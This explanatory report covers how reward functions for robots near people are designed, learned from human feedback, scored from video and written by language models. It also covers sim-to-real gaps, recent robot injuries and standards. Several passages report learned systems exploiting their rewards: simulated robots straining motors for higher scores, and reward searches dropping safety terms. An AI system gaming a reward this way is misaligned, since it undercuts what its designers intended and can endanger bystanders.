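Engineers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. Someone who designed a self-driving car only in clear weather may have forgotten to make it slow down on wet roads. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and others introduced in 2017, allows for such omissions by treating the written reward as a clue to what the designer wanted.

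The method assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour in the situations the designer considered. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, express this as

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned by the resulting behaviour),

where β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses this formula to work out which true rewards are plausible.

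Suppose an engineer tests a delivery robot in an empty building and writes a reward that doesn't mention people. The true penalty for passing close to someone might be 0, 1 or 10 points. The best behaviour in an empty building is the same in all three cases, so the written reward gives no evidence about which penalty is right. A robot that takes the reward literally uses a penalty of 0. One that treats the three values as equally likely and averages them uses about 3.7, and one that plans for the worst case uses 10. The worst-case robot gives the first visitor plenty of room, but it may also be more likely to freeze in a crowd.

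Ratner and colleagues used the same idea to make rewards easier to write. The designer writes a separate reward for each test environment, and the program infers a common reward that would explain them all. People tried this in a grid world and with a seven-jointed arm working near a person and fragile objects. On average, designing the rewards separately took 51 percent less time than designing one reward that worked in every environment. In new environments, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour was 70 percent smaller. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

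In the grid world, the researchers showed participants the behaviour they were supposed to produce, so the experiment tested how well people can turn a known goal into numbers. That is easier than noticing that a reward has left someone out. As when it learns from a push, the robot can be uncertain about the penalty for passing close to people only if closeness is one of the features it considers.

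### Asking people how the robot is doing

People can also teach a robot by comparing pairs of its runs. The program gives each run a score and models the chance that someone prefers run A to run B as

1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

If run A scores one point higher than run B, the scoring model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit people's choices, and the scores then serve as the reward. In other systems, people rate one run at a time, which is simpler, but designers have to decide when to ask for a rating.

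*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of robots that learned from human feedback. Half were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and only one measured whether people felt safe.

The researchers then ran their own experiment, in which 44 people sorted crates in virtual reality while a humanoid robot carried crates to and from them. Participants gave a thumbs up or down to indicate whether the robot had kept enough distance. One group could do this whenever they liked, while the other group had to answer after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

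| | Chose when to answer | Answered when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of positive answers | 78% | 93% |

People provided more data when they were asked for answers than when they volunteered them, with no detectable increase in mental effort. But the volunteered answers were a better guide to how safe people later said they had felt. They may also have reflected physical danger better, though the evidence for that was weak.

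Coroiu and colleagues suggest that the prompts came at the wrong moment. People answered just after the robot had finished a delivery, when an uncomfortable pass might already have been over. The robot also stopped whenever it came within a metre of anyone, so participants may have considered the distance sufficient even when they disliked it.

The researchers didn't train a robot on these answers, but a reward learned from the prompted ones would have been based on few examples of bad behaviour. Voluntary feedback instead misses people who say nothing. Four other participants gave no feedback, and the researchers excluded them. A robot that learns only from people who speak up could treat silence as a sign of comfort even when people are uncomfortable.

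### Scoring a robot from video

An embodied reward model is a neural network that takes a video of a robot and a description of its task, and scores the robot's behaviour at each moment. Engineers can use the scores to train a policy or to choose between possible actions. One model could score behaviour on many tasks, so engineers wouldn't have to write a reward for each.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compared three such models with human judges:

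- **ReWind** learns from videos of successful robots. A frame 60 percent of the way through a video should score 0.6, and frames from artificially spoiled copies should score zero.
- **GVL** asks a general vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to score the frames in shuffled order.
- **Dopamine** is a vision-language model with further training on estimates of task progress. It also receives a picture of the finished task.

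The researchers used 723 tasks from RoboArena, a project in which people at different sites run robots and rate the results. For each pair of runs that people had rated differently, the researchers checked whether the model ranked the higher-rated run first, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Task | Number of tasks | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 427 | 72–77% |
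| Turning objects and pouring | 98 | low to mid 60s |
| Using tools | 47 | 52–62% |

In another test, the researchers told a robot to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores. When a robot poured nuts and some missed the plate, GVL and ReWind also kept raising their scores.

These tests involved objects rather than injured people, so they don't measure how well the models would recognize danger to a person. But the lid result is a bad sign, because the instruction specified the collision to avoid, and the standard GVL prompt includes a request for low scores for unsafe behaviour.

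Tian and colleagues blame a lack of failures in the training data. Researchers usually collect demonstrations of robots succeeding and discard the rest, so the models learn what progress looks like from data with few real mistakes. ReWind's training shows how this could lead to errors. It uses spoiled copies of successful videos, which don't show what a robot does when something really goes wrong. A lid on its way to the table looks much like a late frame in a successful video, whether or not it has just struck a bowl.

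To test this explanation, they gave GVL examples of failure without retraining it. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks such as picking and placing, but didn't help with tool use. When the examples also included a score for each moment of the failure, accuracy on tool use and pouring rose by about 10 percent. Even if this gain is in percentage points, GVL would still disagree with people on more than a quarter of tool-use comparisons. The examples also came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain might be smaller on a task the robot has not yet failed.

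One objection is that the main problem is what a camera can't see. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these videos well without feeling any forces. That reply works well for spilled nuts but less well for contact with people, because force is hard to judge from video, as the study of iterative reward design suggested. Another proposal is to replace learned scores with rules that a program can check. This seems sensible for people's safety where a sensor can measure the harm directly, as with contact force.

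Failure videos are also harder to collect when the failure would hurt someone. Tian and colleagues suggest saving the mistakes robots already make in routine use and generating others with simulators and video models. For injuries, engineers would have to rely mainly on generated examples.

Vision-language models can also judge how a robot should move among people. *VLM-Social-Nav*, a system in the survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), converts a model's recommendations into a cost that a conventional planner uses. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), 54 people looked at pictures of real scenes and chose between three or four possible paths. In most scenes, the model's top two paths matched the most popular human choices. This result is encouraging, but the test was not strict, because two paths picked at random would include the single most popular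 one 50 to 67 percent of the time. Experts had also already judged the paths feasible, so the test measured manners more than safety.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also run the trial-and-error loop of reward design, writing each reward function as code that engineers can read and check. In Eureka, a well-known 2023 system of this kind, an engineer still has to provide the measure of success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, because Eureka can't define good performance on its own. If the measure ignores people, the search doesn't select for terms that protect them.

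The search for high-scoring rewards can also neglect the safety of the robot itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, explain that a simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search favours rewards without safety terms. They added an instruction to the prompt asking for stable, smooth movement. On a real four-legged robot, the policy from plain Eureka didn't move forward, while one trained on a reward written with the safety instruction walked an average of 4.2 m along a 5 m track. Neither policy had trained with varied simulator physics, so the reward is the most likely reason for the difference. But safety here meant protecting the motors and keeping the robot steady, not protecting bystanders.

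In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) applied language models to robots in crowds. Their system starts with eight candidate rewards, ranks them on recorded runs, refines them with short training sessions and fully trains policies only near the end. The table shows results from a crowd of up to 20 people who ignore the robot and sometimes change destination. All four robots share the same network and training procedure. CARD is another automated system.

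| Source of the reward | Collision rate | Time in people's predicted paths | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, by hand | 7.9% | 4.2% | 0.44 m |
| Eureka | 10.0% | 7.3% | 0.44 m |
| CARD | 6.1% | 7.2% | 0.42 m |
| EvoNav | 4.5% | 7.7% | 0.42 m |

EvoNav's reward cut collisions by more than 40 percent, but the robot spent almost twice as long in places where people were about to walk. In an easier crowd, the share of time it spent in such places nearly tripled, from 3.1 to 8.9 percent.

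The starting reward probably explains much of this. Liu and colleagues' reward penalizes the robot for standing in people's predicted paths. Zhao and colleagues gave the language model a simplified version that scored arriving, colliding and making progress but didn't penalize blocking someone's path. In the later stages, the model received figures for how long the robot spent in people's paths, but the final reward did worse on that measure. The starting code, as printed, also counts a collision only when a person's centre is within the robot's radius, by which time the robot and the person already overlap.

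EvoNav's final rewards penalize the robot for being close to people, and the penalty grows as it gets closer. The prompt included an instruction to penalize being too close to humans, so these rewards don't show that the language model would have added the penalty without it. *From Words to Safety* (2025) reports that systems using language models to design rewards typically treat safety as one penalty among others or leave it out.

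Newer systems hand more of the work to an AI model. In one experiment in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra builds the simulated task and the program that evaluates the robot, then writes and revises the reward. That experiment isn't about people, but a model doing the same work could leave people out of both the reward and the test meant to catch the reward's faults.

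No published study seems to have tested directly whether language models write rewards that protect people without being prompted to. A researcher could describe a task with people nearby, leave safety out of the instructions and count how many of the resulting rewards penalize closeness, hard contact or blocking someone's way. The count should cover the first drafts and the final versions, because a search for higher scores may remove a safety term from the model's first draft.

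## Do the simulated failures carry over to real robots and real people?

Most of the evidence that reward functions can make robots dangerous comes from simulators, which leave out a lot. Some omissions make the robot look more dangerous than a real one would be, and others hide dangers.

| In the simulator | In reality | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians follow one rule and often ignore the robot | Many people step aside, and a few do things no rule predicts | Too many collisions in ordinary places |
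| A person is a disc up to a metre across | A body is narrower, with arms and bags sticking out | Too many body contacts, none with limbs |
| The policy receives exact positions | Sensors miss people | Too few collisions |
| The robot reaches any speed at once | Motors lag and wheels slip | Too few collisions |
| Nobody appears from behind an obstacle | Children run out between parked cars | Too few collisions |
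| Nobody falls over, and neither does the robot | Both can fall | Too little harm per collision |
| A hand is a flat plate that waits in one place | Palms give way, fingers get caught and hands move | Impacts too hard, no trapped fingers |

Yao and colleagues simulated people as discs with radii of 0.3 to 0.5 m. An adult is roughly half a metre wide at the shoulders, so with the largest discs the simulator can record a collision when a real robot would have passed with about 25 cm to spare.

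Their pedestrians aren't easy to predict, since each may switch to a new destination every five time steps, but nothing in the square can hide them. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica hit a child who stepped out from behind a tall SUV. Waymo said the car braked from 17 to 6 mph before contact, and the child had only minor injuries (Thubron, *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*). Braking removed about seven eighths of the car's kinetic energy. Under the standard crowd reward, it would not have reduced the collision penalty, which is the same at any speed.

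The simulations leave out falls. Simulated discs stay upright when they collide, but a light robot can injure a frail person by knocking them down. A humanoid can also fall on someone. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some models now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and people in the industry worry about what happens when one loses power.

### Why a 3 percent collision rate is not an injury forecast

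Yao and colleagues' robot, SoNIC, hit someone in 2.93 percent of runs in its standard test, which put it in a 12-metre square with 20 people who ignored it. The same trained robots had very different collision rates in other crowds.

| Simulated crowd | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| People avoid the robot | 0.08% |
| People ignore it and follow the social force model | 1.04% |
| People ignore it and follow ORCA | 2.93% |
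| The same, but a fifth can walk at up to 2 m/s | 12.75% |

In the social force model, each pedestrian moves as if attracted to their goal and repelled by other people. The highest rate is more than a hundred times the lowest, even though the reward function and the policy are the same.

To forecast injuries, an engineer would need three quantities:

injuries per trip = encounters per trip × collisions per encounter × injuries per collision.

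A crowd simulator estimates how often a robot collides with people in the kind of crowd it simulates. It doesn't show how often a delivery robot meets a crowd like that, or how many of the collisions would hurt anyone.

Applying the SoNIC robot's collision rate directly to Starship's delivery robots gives two very different totals, neither of which is a sensible estimate. Starship says its robots have made 11 million deliveries and travelled 24 million kilometres, according to Rhein-Zeitung. If 2.93 percent of those deliveries had ended in a collision, there would have been about 320,000 collisions. But the SoNIC robot travelled only 24 metres per run, so its rate is also one collision every 830 metres, and at that rate Starship's robots would have had 29 million. The second total is 90 times the first because an average delivery covers more than two kilometres, much of it presumably along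 nearly empty pavements.

Comparisons between robots carry over better, but not always. Among ORCA pedestrians, a robot controlled by ORCA collided about twice as often as Liu and colleagues' robot (27.5 against 13.2 percent), but among social force pedestrians it collided less often (4.9 against 7.5 percent). The penalty for entering people's space and predicted paths had a more consistent effect. It lowered the average collision rate in all three crowds that ignored the robot, though by amounts similar to the variation between training runs. So outside the simulator, a reward's effect is more likely to keep its direction than its size.

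### What 360 real handovers can show

In the physical trial by Mulkana and colleagues, 12 healthy volunteers each held out five objects in two positions, three times per position, for a total of 360 handovers. The peak force was below 10 N in every trial, below 7 N in 95 percent of trials, and below 3 N in most.

The real contacts were gentler than the simulated ones, which averaged 9.9 N. The shield, rather than the reward, may explain some of the difference. Real palms are also softer than a rigid plate, and the researchers had told participants to act cautiously. Forces varied noticeably from person to person and were higher for a cylinder or a screw than for a cube.

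Two details make the force figures a little less certain. The sensor sits in the robot's wrist, behind the gripper, so in a brief impact part of the force on the palm goes into stopping the gripper and doesn't reach the sensor. The true peak may have been higher. The statistical tests also have degrees of freedom that fit eight participants, not twelve, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

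The trial was also too small to separate the effect of the shield from that of the training. In simulation, the policy without a shield exceeded 50 N in at most 0.2 percent of runs. At that rate, 360 handovers without the shield would have about an even chance of matching the trial's record of no violations.

A much smaller experiment could test the reward without hurting anyone, using a dummy hand with a force sensor. The arm trained only to reach the hand exceeded 50 N in 52 percent of simulated runs. If the real arm behaves similarly, at least one of twenty unshielded reaches towards the dummy hand would almost certainly exceed 50 N. Twenty more reaches by an arm trained with the full reward would show whether the force term reduces the force.

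### SoNIC on a real robot

Yao and colleagues ran SoNIC, without retraining it, on a small wheeled robot on an outdoor terrace larger than 15 by 20 metres. In one encounter, the robot detected someone whose path would cross its own. It slowed down, steered behind them and had passed them about two and a half seconds later. It also reached a goal through dense groups of people, and travelled more than 20 metres towards a goal that the program kept moving ahead of it.

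These runs are examples, and the paper doesn't give the number of attempts or collisions, so readers can't use them to check the 2.93 percent figure. They do show that a policy trained among discs can give way to a real person, which was far from certain.

Much of a real robot lies outside the reward's influence. In the researchers' robot, a laser scanner sweeps the area about six times a second. One neural network detects people in the scan, a tracking program follows them, and another network predicts their paths. The learned policy then chooses a velocity, which further code clips and smooths to suit the wheels. The scanner failures the researchers reported happen at the start of this chain, and the tracker may add to the problem. It discards anyone the detector picked up in less than 90 percent of scans, which removes false alarms but could also remove a real person who is partly hidden.

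In tests with real people, passing distance would be a better way to compare two rewards than collision rate, because it can be measured in every encounter. Reliably distinguishing a 5 percent collision rate from a 3 percent one would take about 1,500 runs with each reward, and the robot would hit people about 120 times in total. To compare passing distances, researchers could run the same robot in the same hall with a policy trained on each reward, while someone stands ready to stop it. A few dozen encounters might be enough to reveal a large difference.

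### Recent injuries and their reported causes

No public account of the injuries below traces the harm to a reward function. Workplace accident files or court records may contain such a case, but none seems to be widely known.

The best-known incident happened on 1 June 2026, at a botanical garden's amusement park in Urumqi, China. A Unitree G1 humanoid performing martial arts turned and kicked a boy of about six in the stomach. He was not seriously hurt, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. The boy's parent said the park's manager was operating the robot, according to 林's Hong Kong news report, *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*. 星岛头条's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026) reports that someone hung up when a Chinese newspaper phoned the park, and that city officials gave no explanation either.

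The reward could have contributed even if someone was operating the robot remotely. An operator may only choose a routine, while software moves the joints. If engineers trained that software by reinforcement learning, the reward could have scored balance and the shape of the kick but had no term for the audience. There is no evidence that this happened, and either way, a barrier would have kept the boy out of reach.

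An earlier kick did more damage, and its cause is better documented. On 12 November 2025, a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while she was visiting a science museum in Xiangyang with her kindergarten. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (羊城晚报, Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) reports that, according to local authorities, the robot was in a test rehearsal and staff had misjudged the safe distance. The museum also said that the operator had made an error. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊, China Newsweek, 2026) adds that the operator was still in training. The family asked for training records and received none.

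The same article describes a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall that left its planned path at a shopping centre in Chengdu in February 2026. It moved towards the crowd and knocked over an older person, who had soft-tissue bruising. The article doesn't explain why the robot changed course. A learned policy, a positioning error or a wrong command could have caused it.

A Starship delivery robot ran a red light in Tallinn in October 2026. The company's chief operating officer blamed a failure to interpret the signals, according to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*. It was dark, a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights, and the robot's light sensor wasn't working properly. He added that the lack of vehicles approaching the robot may have influenced its decision to cross. This concerns how the robot made its decision as well as what it saw, but he didn't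 say whether a learned policy or a written rule was responsible.

The Tallinn injuries also show a gap in the usual safety metrics. The injured passengers fell when the bus braked, and the robot didn't touch any of them. A crowd simulator that counts only contact between the robot and people would not count their injuries.

### Why the reward is hard to trace

A robot's reward function usually isn't stored on the robot. The company uses it to train the policy, then installs only the policy. An investigator who takes the robot apart may find millions of network weights but no record of what they were trained to maximize. The reward function stays in the training code, which companies seldom publish.

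It can be hard even to establish that the policy chose the harmful movement, because detectors, trackers, written rules, safety filters and remote operators all affect what the robot does. In an Arizona lawsuit, for example, Trudy Perez alleges that a Starship robot reversed into her and knocked her down in 2023, when she was a 73-year-old parking attendant. Her complaint blames defective software and sensors, and also a remote operator who either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong*. Starship disputes liability and argues that Perez contributed to her own injuries, according to Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*.

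Courts may never need to settle such questions. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) describes strict product liability, under which an injured person can win by showing that a product was defective, without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. This makes compensation easier to get, but a case can end without anyone identifying the reward as the cause. Private settlements can have the same effect, and the company running the Xiangyang museum settled with the girl's family on confidential terms.

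An investigator could tell which part failed from a log of what the robot detected, what the policy proposed and what the motors did. If the policy failed, engineers could recreate the encounter in simulation and check whether the reward favoured the harmful movement. They would need the original reward function, so the company would have to archive it with each version of the policy.

### What operators and standards have to record

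Existing rules focus on the accident itself. In Estonia, a delivery robot's operator must notify the emergency services if someone is injured or killed and the operator can tell, for example through a camera. After the Tallinn crash, ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* quoted a transport official who said the national accident database listed no casualty accidents involving delivery robots, but warned that some might have gone unreported. Starship staff don't watch every robot continuously, so an operator could also miss an injury.

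Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw largely on press reports, and the press can be slow to hear of an injury. The Xiangyang kick became national news only in August 2026, nine months after it happened. Makers of humanoids told Mint that they knew of no serious injuries. They may have been sincere, but nobody has a complete count of injuries to check their claim against.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They advise a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, half the usual speed of the simulated crowd robots, and require a robot to update information about its own body at least 200 times a second. They also set out a common simulation platform so that different companies' robots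 undergo the same tests. The Beijing Daily (北京日报) account of the standards, *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), doesn't mention any duty to store those updates or report injuries.

The international standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots that need power to stay upright, including two-legged and four-legged ones. Publication is planned for May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. The developers' public description focuses on falls after a loss of power and doesn't mention incident records. A separate ISO group is working on data sets for humanoids, but the description doesn't specify whether these will include accidents.
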